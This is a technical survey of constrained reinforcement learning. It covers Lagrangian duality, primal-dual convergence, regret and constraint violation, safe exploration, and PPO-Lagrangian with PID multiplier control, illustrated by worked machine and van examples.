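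*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) derives a similar almost-zero gap for constraints on risk measures, which give bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average. It relies on a condition that makes its Lagrangian form exact, and without it the solution is only approximate.

### The right price does not give the right policy

Strong duality guarantees that the best multiplier gives the optimal value of the constrained problem, but not that it identifies a policy that achieves it. At λ = 1.5, always slow, always fast, and every policy in between have the same Lagrangian, 1.15. These include the best policy under the limit, which works fast 27.8% of the time, but optimizing the Lagrangian doesn't distinguish it from the others. A standard solver would probably return one of the two extremes. Changing λ slightly doesn't help either.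 At 1.49 the only optimal policy is always fast, which breaks the limit, and at 1.51 it is always slow.

This always happens when the best policy under the limits has to randomise, because the Lagrangian problem still has a deterministic solution, which is not optimal for the constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy. But if Alice always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only the uniform strategy is safe for her. Similarly, the right policy at λ = 1.5 is the one that leaves no reason to change λ. Always choosing fast exceeds the limit, which calls for a higher λ, and always choosing slow stays well under it, which calls for a lower one.

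When the model is known, the problem is easy to fix by mixing the tied policies so that the cost equals the limit. A learning algorithm that alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier may swing between the two extremes indefinitely. Lu and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness to the Lagrangian, which breaks the ties but moves the solution slightly away from the true optimum.

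*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the difficulty in a three-state monitoring task. From the base R₀, an agent moves to region R₁ or R₂. From either region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between the two available actions with equal probability, it achieves this by spending a third of its time in each state.

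The agent cannot learn to do this from any fixed weighting of the rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a step at the base and λ₁ and λ₂ for steps in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the optimal policy is to be at the base every other step, which is too often. If the larger weight is above 1, the optimal policy is to stay in that region forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every state gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, including the right one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained problems and problems with fixed weights are not equivalent, and they do not consider the example contrived.

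### Making the multipliers part of the state

Their remedy is to let the price keep moving while the agent works. In training, the policy receives the multipliers as an additional input, and a standard algorithm teaches it to maximise the priced reward for whatever multipliers it is given. In operation, the agent follows this policy for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch, and then updates each multiplier:

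λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost in the epoch − d)),

where η is a small step size. The multiplier acts as a memory of how far the agent has overspent so far.

In the machine example, the trained policy would work fast when λ is below 1.5 and slowly when it is above. A long fast epoch raises λ by about 0.186η, because the machine is broken 28.6% of the time against a limit of 10%. A slow epoch lowers it by 0.1η. For λ to stay close to 1.5, about 35% of the epochs have to be fast. This is the same mixture that the linear program found, but here it results from the updates to λ and doesn't have to be calculated in advance.

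Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average costs of a run then meet the limits with probability one. This is a stronger safety guarantee than a limit on the expected cost, which the operator's single coin toss on the first day also meets. They also prove that the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the distance between a single step's cost and its limit. For the machine with η = 0.01, the loss in reward is at most about 0.004 per step. The proof assumes a Slater condition and that the average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost.

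They also tested the method in a square area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs, of 200,000 steps each, met all four requirements.

The guarantee covers only the long run. The machine is over its limit during a fast epoch, and longer epochs mean longer violations. The agent must also keep measuring its costs and updating the multipliers for as long as it operates, because if it stops, it is left with whichever extreme policy it was following. A mixture of all the policies it passed through would avoid this, but the mixture is hard to represent as a single network without storing every set of parameters.

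### Can a single reward express a constraint?

The tie at the optimal multiplier bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that CMDPs contradict a literal reading of this hypothesis, because they cannot in general be rewritten as ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for a larger class of problems, whose goals are convex functions of the occupation measure. It shows that a reward that depends only on the state and action, and not on time, cannot in general express these goals.

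*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives a related example without costs. A process has two states with two actions each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. No single reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too.

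Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, accept that constraints can express preferences that a single reward cannot, but question whether those preferences are rational. They prove that a reward based on the latest step, with a discount that may also depend on that step, can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when an outcome is delayed. Constraints violate one of the classic four, the independence axiom, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.

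The machine example shows the violation. Let A be the best policy under the 10% limit, B the policy of always running fast, and C the policy of always running slow. The operator prefers A to B because B is not allowed. Now suppose the operator must choose between two lotteries. One selects A with probability 0.3, the other selects B with probability 0.3, and both select C otherwise. Under the lottery with B, the machine is broken 8.6% of the time on average, which is within the limit, and earns 1.13. Under the lottery with A, it earns 1.05, so the operator now prefers the lottery with B.

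Whether this counts against constraints depends on what the limit is for. A company with a hundred machines and a shared repair crew may have good reason to run thirty fast because the other seventy run slowly. Its limit is a shared budget, and the independence axiom rules out such budgets. If the limit protects people from a single dangerous machine, the reversal is a warning, because the lottery makes an unacceptable policy look acceptable by averaging it with a safe one.

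Adding the multiplier to the state does not make the literal hypothesis true. The trained policy maximises the multiplier-adjusted reward as if the multiplier would keep its current value forever, while a separate rule updates the multiplier. Together, the policy and the update rule meet the limits, but they do not maximise any single fixed reward.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

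Zero duality gap depends on the set of occupation measures being convex, and it may not be when the model is uncertain. In a robust CMDP, the transition probabilities can take any values in a given uncertainty set, and the aim is to maximize the worst-case reward while keeping worst-case costs within their limits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, gave what they describe as the first example of such a problem with a positive duality gap.

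It has two states, which can be pictured as a van's depot and a checkpoint. The van earns 1 per step at the depot and nothing at the checkpoint, but must spend a minimum amount of discounted time at the checkpoint. At the depot, it sets out with probability u and otherwise stays. A trip succeeds with some probability k between 0.25 and 0.75, and from the checkpoint the van always returns on the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

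Let T be the expected discounted time at the depot. After each step there, the van is back one step later with probability 1 − uk and two steps later with probability uk, so

T = 1 + γ(1 − uk)T + γ²uk·T, which gives T = 1/(1 − γ + uk(γ − γ²)).

The discounted time at the checkpoint is γuk·T. The worst case for the reward is k = 0.75, because successful trips take the van away from the depot. The worst case for the requirement is k = 0.25. Substituting these values gives

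worst-case reward = 16/(8 + 3u), and worst-case checkpoint time = 2u/(8 + u).

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a required checkpoint time of 1, but no policy can meet that, since the worst-case time is at most 2/9. Their formulas give a valid example if the requirement is 1/9 instead. The reward falls as u rises, so the van should set out just often enough to meet the requirement. Solving 2u/(8 + u) = 1/9 gives u = 8/17, or about 47%, and a worst-case reward of 1.70.

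The Lagrangian is 16/(8 + 3u) + λ(2u/(8 + u) − 1/9). Ma and colleagues use its derivative to show that, as u increases, it only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises. Its maximum is therefore at u = 0 or u = 1, where it equals 2 − λ/9 or 16/11 + λ/9. These values are equal at λ = 27/11, where the dual function reaches its minimum of 19/11, or about 1.727. Even at this λ, a duality gap of about 0.027 remains.

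A van that tosses a fair coin at the start, and then either always sets out or never does, reaches the dual value exactly. Its worst-case reward is the average of 2 and 16/11, and its worst-case checkpoint time is the average of 0 and 2/9. With a known model, a policy that randomises at each step could reproduce these averages. Here it would have to set out 42% of the time to match the coin's reward when k = 0.75, but 47% of the time to match its checkpoint time when k = 0.25, so no single u matches both. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) gives the general reason: the worst-case occupation measures need not form a convex set, so the Slater condition no longer guarantees a zero duality gap.

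*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) allows such an initial draw among policies and proves that strong duality then holds under the Slater condition. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, which classically concerns policies that randomise at each step. In practice, the limit would also hold only on average over the draw, so half of the vans would never visit the checkpoint.

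Uncertainty does not always create a gap. Suppose the machine's breakdown probability under fast work is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3. Under every policy, 0.3 is the worst case for both the reward and the downtime, so the robust problem is an ordinary CMDP with that probability. The best policy is to work fast 18.5% of the time when the machine is normal, which guarantees an average reward of 1.07. In the van example, by contrast, the two worst cases are different models.

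Strong duality can also fail for reasons other than uncertainty. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a limit on the highest cost reached, rather than the expected total, can leave a duality gap even when the Slater condition holds. Such a limit is not linear in the occupation measure.

### A method without multipliers

Ma and colleagues propose Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), an algorithm that uses no multipliers. It records the best worst-case reward found so far and treats it as another constraint. At each step it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and costs. If the policy violates a safety limit by more than a set tolerance, RRPO changes the policy to reduce that violation. If the limits hold but the reward has fallen too far below the recorded best, it changes the policy to raise the reward. If everything is within tolerance, it saves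 the policy and updates the record.

After T steps, the expected shortfall in worst-case reward is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, measured as the largest distance between two of its models. The permitted violation of the safety limits includes a similar term. More computation does not remove these uncertainty terms, so the guarantee is weakest when the model is most uncertain. The first version of the paper omitted this dependence, and the authors added it after discussion on the public review site OpenReview. By their account, a rival method by Kitamura and colleagues converges to the exact solution but needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps for accuracy ε, compared with 1/ε² for RRPO.

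In their experiments, RRPO learned a longer but safer route across a grid that could turn slippery, while a similar method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest route. On a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use, a robust method without constraints earned the most reward but broke the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more than a robust primal-dual method. That comparison does not show that multipliers must fail under uncertainty. A positive gap removes the usual proof that a primal-dual algorithm will converge to the best policy, but Ma and colleagues note that it does not rule out convergence.

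## Which primal-dual algorithms are proved to converge, and to what?

When the model is known and the duality gap is zero, some multiplier gives the best constrained value. A primal-dual method searches for that multiplier and the policy together, alternating small updates to each, so it does not have to solve a full MDP for every multiplier it tries. The basic method provably converges to the best policy within the limits, but only as a mixture of all the policies it produces along the way. Proofs that its final policy converges came later and require changes to the method.

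### The basic loop

Suppose the current policy is π and the current multiplier is λ. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return of the priced reward r − λc when the controller takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. One round of the loop has two steps:

- In every state, multiply each probability π(a|s) by exp(η Q(s,a)), then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
- Replace λ by max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)).

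η and α are step sizes. The first step is a natural policy gradient step, which follows the gradient of the Lagrangian upward but measures step length by how much the action probabilities change. The second is the multiplier update of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, now run during training, after every policy step. Many versions also cap λ at λ_max.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the history of such methods. Versions from 2002 and 2012 were proved to converge eventually, but with no bound on how long that takes. NPG-PD, which Ding and colleagues published in 2020, is essentially the loop above. Its proof gives a convergence rate for problems with a single safety limit, assuming a Slater condition and exact gradients, but only for the average over all rounds.

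The machine's policy is a single number, p. For a given λ, choosing fast work once is better than choosing slow work by 0.4(1.5 − λ)/(1 + 0.4p). The first step adds η times this difference to ln(p/(1 − p)), so fast work becomes more likely when λ is below 1.5 and less likely when it is above. The table starts from p = 50% and λ = 0. Both step sizes are 5, which is large but lets a full cycle fit into a few rows.

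| Round | Probability of fast work | Share of time broken | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 27.0% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 97% | 27.9% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 96% | 27.7% | 2.63 |
| 4 | 81% | 24.5% | 3.36 |
| 5 | 21% | 7.7% | 3.24 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.4% | 2.76 |
| 9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.26 |
| 12 | 1% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 13 | 16% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 14 | 76% | 23.2% | 0.66 |

The multiplier λ passes its correct value of 1.5 in round 2. By then the policy is weighted so heavily towards fast work that it takes three more rounds to reverse direction, and λ meanwhile climbs to more than twice its correct value. The same overshoot then happens in the other direction. The cycle repeats about every 13 rounds, and the policy passes through the correct 27.8% without settling there.

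Smaller steps make the cycle longer but do not end it. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) simulated a random process with five states, five actions and five-step episodes. They had to make the reward conflict with the constraint, because otherwise the limit is usually easy to meet. The learning rate changed how fast the basic method oscillated but not how far, and the method kept breaking its limit indefinitely.

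### Why the mixture converges

The proof treats the loop as a game between two players, one choosing policies and the other choosing Lagrange multipliers. With suitable step sizes, each player does nearly as well on average as its best fixed choice would have. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the players' average shortfalls from that benchmark after T rounds, and let V* be the best value achievable under the limit.

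The best feasible policy has a Lagrangian of at least V* at every price, so the average Lagrangian over the T rounds is at least V* − ε₁. For any fixed λ between 0 and λ_max, it is also at most ε₂ above what the same policies would have scored at that λ. Write J̄_r and J̄_c for the average reward and cost of the T policies, which are also the expected reward and cost of a mixture that draws one of them at random. Then

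J̄_r − λ (J̄_c − d) ≥ V* − ε₁ − ε₂ for every λ between 0 and λ_max.

Setting λ = 0 shows that the mixture's reward is nearly optimal, and setting λ = λ_max bounds how far it exceeds the safety limit. Each unit of excess can gain at most λ* in reward, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, so the excess is at most (ε₁ + ε₂)/(λ_max − λ*).

This argument does not limit the cost of any single policy. The machine's first 13 policies have an average downtime of 9.3% and an average reward of 1.14, so the mixture meets the limit and comes close to the best possible reward of 1.15. Yet four of the 13 leave the machine broken between 24% and 28% of the time. An operator who draws one policy and keeps it has a 31% chance of getting one of those four. Drawing again every month would bring long-run downtime back to about 9.3%, but some months would be very bad.

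The other difficulty is having to store every policy. When the states fit in a table, a single policy can replace the mixture. It is found by averaging the policies' occupation measures, then dividing the average for each state-action pair by the total for that state. For the machine, this gives p = 25.8%, with the same shares as the mixture. This method does not carry over to neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their occupation measures.

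Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that people therefore deploy the last policy in practice, even though the mixture guarantee does not cover it. For the machine, the result then depends on when training stops. If it stops after round 4, the operator gets 24.5% downtime. If it stops after round 9, the operator gets a machine that practically never works fast.

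### Repairs that make the last policy converge

The swings occur because policies tie at λ = 1.5 and the best policy jumps as λ crosses that value. Entropy regularisation adds a small bonus for randomness, equal to τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus, each value of λ has exactly one best policy, which changes gradually with λ.

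With τ = 0.1, the machine works fast 36% of the time under its best policy at λ = 1.6 and 21% at λ = 1.8. At λ = 1.706 it works fast 27.8% of the time, which is the optimum under the limit. The bonus changes the value of λ that gives this solution but not the solution itself, because the downtime limit alone determines p. With more states and actions, the bonus also distorts the policy probabilities that the limit does not determine, by an amount that shrinks with τ.

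A second repair pulls the multiplier towards zero. The update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − αμ) λ + α (J_c(π) − d)),

where μ is a small positive number. This damps the swings, but λ now comes to rest where J_c(π) − d = μλ, which means a small permanent violation. For the machine with τ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, downtime settles at 11.6%. Making μ smaller reduces the violation and slows convergence, and planning against a slightly tighter limit can cancel it.

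Dual descent nearly solves the entropy-regularised problem for the current multiplier λ before updating λ. The regularisation makes the dual function smooth as well as convex, and the function's slope at λ is the amount by which the best policy for that λ stays under the limit. Ordinary gradient descent finds the minimum, and solving the problem once more at the final λ gives a single policy to deploy. The drawback is that the policy optimiser must run many times for each update of λ.

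The augmented Lagrangian method uses neither regulariser. It adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian and maximises

J_r(π) − (β/2) [ max(0, J_c(π) − d + λ/β)² − λ²/β² ],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For the machine at λ = 1.5, this has a unique maximum at exactly 10% downtime, so the tie disappears without any lasting bias. Starting from λ = 0 with β = 10, the best policy has a downtime of 25%. The update then adds β/2 times the violation to λ, which gives 0.75, and the next policies have downtimes of 17.5%, 13.75% and so on, halving the excess each time.

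The inner problem makes this method computationally demanding. The effective weight on a unit of cost, λ + β(J_c(π) − d), depends on the policy's own total cost, so the reward changes as the policy changes and the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP. The augmented Lagrangian paper, from May 2026, proves that about 1/ε² outer rounds bring the final policy within ε of the best reward and of satisfying every limit. With a table of states and actions, solving the inner problems brings the total to about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. A larger β enforces the limits more strongly, but too large a value makes the inner problem badly conditioned and so harder to solve.

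### How fast the last policy converges

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues published a method that ranges from dual descent to a simple primal-dual loop, depending on the number K of policy steps between updates of λ. It uses both the entropy bonus and regularization of the multipliers.

The paper's opening example has only two actions and effectively no states. The first action earns a reward of 1, and the second earns nothing but must be chosen at least 70% of the time, so the best policy is to choose the first 30% of the time and the second 70%. Over 1,000 steps, NPG-PD kept oscillating around this policy, while the paper's method with K = 1 settled on it.

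The main results give the number of gradient evaluations needed to get within ε of the best reward and of every limit, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dual descent needs about 1/ε². With a single policy step per update of λ, the number rises to about 1/ε⁵. One step from the previous policy is enough because a small change in λ changes the best policy only slightly.

A refined proof lowers the count for one policy step per multiplier update to about 1/ε^3.5. It relies on each natural policy gradient step roughly squaring the remaining error, which happens only near the target. The method must therefore start with a good policy for the initial Lagrange multiplier, and finding one takes a few dozen or a few hundred extra steps. With K policy steps per update, the count is 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), so two steps give 1/ε^2.75, and the exponent approaches 2 as K grows.

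Earlier work obtained some of these rates under stricter assumptions. In 2022, Ying, Ding and Lavaei obtained a rate of 1/ε² with an accelerated form of dual descent. In 2023, Ding and colleagues proved a last-iterate rate for a regularised primal-dual loop with one limit, and Müller and colleagues then extended the result to several limits for episodes of fixed length.

| Method | Evaluations for error ε | Limits | Every state must be a possible start | Other conditions |
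|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022 | 1/ε² | several | yes | nearly solves each priced problem |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | one | yes | keeps all action probabilities above a floor |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | several | no | fixed episode length |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | several | yes | nearly solves each inner problem |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | 1/ε² | several | no | nearly solves each priced problem |
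| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ | several | no | none |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step, refined | 1/ε^3.5 | several | no | good initial policy |

Under these bounds, making the error ε ten times smaller multiplies the work by 100 for dual descent, about 3,200 for the refined single-step method, 100,000 for the simpler version and ten billion for the method of Müller and colleagues. These are worst-case guarantees, and Müller and colleagues report that their method did much better in simulation than their bound. Some papers prove that the work grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but the constants in those results may be unbounded, or the rate may hold only once ε is very small.

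The fourth column matters because many tasks violate the requirement that every state be a possible start. For example, a robot may start each attempt from its charging station, or a machine may always be delivered in working order. Dropping this requirement is the main theoretical advance in the October paper, but its experiments do not test this because they start in a state drawn uniformly from all states.

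Those experiments used two grid worlds, with 21 and 25 states, where the new method converged faster than five earlier ones and did not oscillate. The step sizes were far larger than the theory allows. In the 25-state problem, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.0001, the bound on the multiplier's step size is 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the smallest step tested was 0.0001, 500 times larger. The method can therefore converge with steps the proof doesn't cover, but how much larger they can be has to be determined by experiment.

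For large problems, the refined rate also holds for log-linear policies, whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of given features. The features must represent the value of every action with an error of order ε⁴, which for ε = 0.01 is 10⁻⁸, up to a constant factor. Earlier results of this kind required even smaller errors, down to order ε¹⁶. None of these theorems covers general neural networks.

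### Learning the model while meeting the limits

So far the algorithm could compute the exact return of any policy. In online learning it has to estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its own experience, one episode at a time, and its mistakes have real consequences. Researchers measure those mistakes with two running totals over K episodes. The regret is the reward lost compared with the best feasible policy:

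Regret = Σ [ J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k) ].

The other total is the violation, and it comes in a soft and a hard version:

soft violation = max(0, Σ [ J_c(π_k) − d ]),

hard violation = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

Soft violation lets episodes below the limit offset those above it, while hard violation adds up every excess with no offset. The machine's first 13 rounds have zero soft violation because their average downtime, 9.3%, is below the limit. Their hard violation is 0.67, and every further cycle adds about 0.6. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that, in general, hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero.

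Which version is appropriate depends on the limit. A monthly energy budget can tolerate a bad day followed by a good one. A car that hits a wall gains nothing from driving extra carefully the next time, an example that Müller and colleagues use. (The regret has a hard version too, in which an unsafe policy's extra reward cannot make up for another policy's losses.)

In a good algorithm, both totals grow more slowly than K, so their averages per episode go to zero. In 2020 Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta showed that a learner can keep the growth of both hard totals to about √K by solving a linear program in every episode. For their faster primal-dual methods, they proved this rate only for the soft totals, which allow cancellation between episodes. They left open whether a primal-dual method could achieve it for the hard totals.

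Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method, proving that its hard totals grow at most on the order of K^0.93. They combined the two regularisers with optimism, the standard exploration technique of treating rarely tried actions as better than the data so far suggest. The guarantee means that, for any fixed tolerance, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than that tolerance goes to zero, though very slowly. Halving the bound on the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a √K rate.

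Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, closed this gap with a different rule for the multiplier. The multiplier is zero when the current policy appears to meet the limit under optimistic estimates, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the length of an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet all the limits. This penalty is large enough that a policy can never gain more reward by breaking a limit than it loses to the penalty. The hard totals for regret and violation then both grow like √K, apart from logarithmic factors.

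The machine example shows why such a crude rule can work. An ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it is still rising when the policy has begun to change direction. The two-valued multiplier depends only on the latest policy, so it cannot build up. Suppose its high value is 3 and the policy step is 0.1. Once p reaches 27.8%, the multiplier switches between 0 and 3, and p stays within about one percentage point of the optimum. However, the method requires the margin ρ in advance, and its regret bound grows as ρ shrinks, because a small margin requires a very large multiplier.

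These totals may also leave out part of the harm. Zhou and colleagues study problems where the learner has to discover the features that govern the transitions, which requires some random actions. They distinguish the policy the algorithm computes in each round from the one it executes, which includes those random actions. For the computed policies, regret and soft violation grow like √K. For the executed policies, the best rates they prove are K^(3/4) with soft violation and K^(7/8) with hard violation. The rates for the executed policies are the relevant ones for safety, because a collision during exploration damages a robot as much as any other collision.

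Under hard violation, one step can still compensate for another within an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also prevents this by limiting the expected cost at every step. The learner may exceed the limit while exploring, but the total excess must grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The analysis generally assumes only that a safe policy exists from the starting state, and the learner does not need to know that policy.

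### No violations at any point in learning

A primal-dual algorithm can find a policy that breaks no limit by aiming for a stricter one. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the limit by a small margin that covers the remaining error. It needs about 1/ε² samples to find a policy with zero violation and a reward within ε of the best, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier result. Tightening the limit lowers the reward by roughly the multiplier times the margin, or 0.015 per percentage point of downtime for the machine. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also tightens the limit when it is strict, and loosens it slightly when small violations are acceptable.

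The result of Bai and colleagues applies to the final policy. Their learner also has a simulator that can sample what follows any action in any state, so it can make its mistakes there. Without a simulator, a learner with no prior knowledge cannot avoid some violations. Müller and colleagues note that a learner that knows neither the costs nor the transitions cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once.

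The usual extra assumption is a known policy that meets every limit with room to spare. For driving, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. The room to spare makes exploration possible. Suppose the operator knows that running slowly never breaks the machine and that repairs take two steps on average, but doesn't know the probability u that fast work breaks it. If the machine works fast with probability p, its downtime is 2up/(1 + 2up), which stays within 10% as long as p is at most 1/(18u).

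Before any trials, u could be as high as 1, so the operator can safely work fast 5.6% of the time. Once trials establish that u is at most 0.4, this share rises to 13.9%, and it approaches the optimal 27.8% as the upper bound on u approaches the true value of 0.2. Expected downtime never exceeds the limit. If the known policy already reached the 10% limit, the operator could not safely run even the first trial.

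Li and colleagues' algorithm for several competing rewards uses the highest costs and highest rewards consistent with the data. With high probability, every policy it executes over T episodes meets the limits, whether they apply to the whole episode or to single steps, and the final policy's distance from the optimum shrinks like 1/√T. The final policy is computed from the averaged occupation measure, so it is a single policy rather than a random draw.

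The main version needs a strictly safe policy and that policy's costs. If the learner is given the policy but not its costs, it can estimate them conservatively and still avoid all violations. If it is given neither, it must first find a safe policy, and the total violation is then bounded by a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also uses a strictly feasible policy, but only in an initial phase. This phase causes no violations but can lose reward in every episode, and the optimistic exploration that follows may cause violations.

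*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows that, when the process is linear in known features, the learner needs the safe policy in only a logarithmic number of episodes. The learner still has zero violation in every episode, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) treats the safety limit itself as a random quantity that the learner has to estimate, and bounds the regret and violation of policies planned against a pessimistic estimate.

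*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers robots and other systems with continuous states. It assumes that some policy is safe by a fixed margin under every model of the dynamics consistent with prior knowledge. The algorithm draws a finite set of plausible models and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the models differ less, and the algorithm can accept policies it would have rejected earlier. When the models come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability.

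The proof requires a number of models that grows exponentially with the state dimension, although Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. They also tested a version that replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. This version scales to larger control problems, but the proof does not cover it.

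## How well do Lagrangian methods work with neural networks?

With neural networks, Lagrangian methods can bring the average cost close to its limit by the end of training, but the cost often exceeds the limit earlier in training, and the results depend heavily on tuning. The convergence proofs do not cover general networks, so the evidence comes from experiments. Most of these use Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that grew out of a benchmark by Ray and colleagues. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in circles, and it incurs a cost when it runs into a hazard. In the velocity tasks, it incurs a cost for moving too fast. Experimenters often set the limit at a total cost of 25 per episode.

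### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline, adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each iteration has four parts. The numbers below are the settings from *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025).

1. The current policy acts for 20,000 steps, and the program records every state, action, reward and cost.
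2. Two networks called critics predict the discounted reward and the discounted cost still to come from each state. Comparing these predictions with what followed gives each action a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c. These estimate how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average action in that state.
3. The algorithm combines the two into A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ) and makes actions with a positive A more likely. It goes over the data up to 40 times, but its objective gives no further credit once an action's probability has moved by more than 20% in the favoured direction.
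4. The multiplier update is the same as in the basic loop, with the average episode cost as J_c and a step size η of 0.035.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, so that its combined advantage is (2 − λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 this is 0.5, and the action becomes more likely. At λ = 3 it is −0.25, and the action becomes less likely. Many implementations divide by 1 + λ to prevent a large multiplier from producing a huge policy step.

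The designer still has to choose the starting value of λ and its learning rate η. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a widely used software library, warns that results are sensitive to both. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit.

### Why the cost overshoots

The multiplier responds late partly because it adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit. The policy then takes many iterations to respond because PPO restricts each change. The cost critic also lags because it has to learn the value of a policy that has just changed.

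Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier's swings trail those of the cost by 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle, which is a sign of this delay. The machine's loop has the same pattern. Its downtime peaks in round 2, but λ peaks in round 4, just before downtime falls below the limit.

Noise in the cost estimate makes the problem worse. An episode of the Goal task lasts 1,000 steps, so 20,000 steps give 20 episode costs to average. If these have a standard deviation of 40, the average has a standard error of about 9, more than a third of the usual limit. A few atypical episodes can therefore raise λ when the policy is safe or lower it when the policy is unsafe.

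Updating the multiplier λ more slowly would average out more of the noise, and the classical convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. But Stooke and colleagues note that many unsafe iterations may then pass before the penalty takes full effect.

### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues treat training as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The cost is the measured quantity, the limit is the target and λ is the control input. In these terms, the plain update is integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They added the two other terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the most common type in industry. With ξ_k = J_c(π_k) − d as the violation in iteration k, the multiplier is

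λ = max(0, K_P ξ_k + K_I I_k + K_D ∂_k),

where I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + ξ_k) and ∂_k = max(0, J_c(π_k) − J_c(π_{k−1})).

The proportional term depends only on the current violation, so it disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still under the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it does not loosen the penalty early. The designer has to choose the gains K_P, K_I and K_D.

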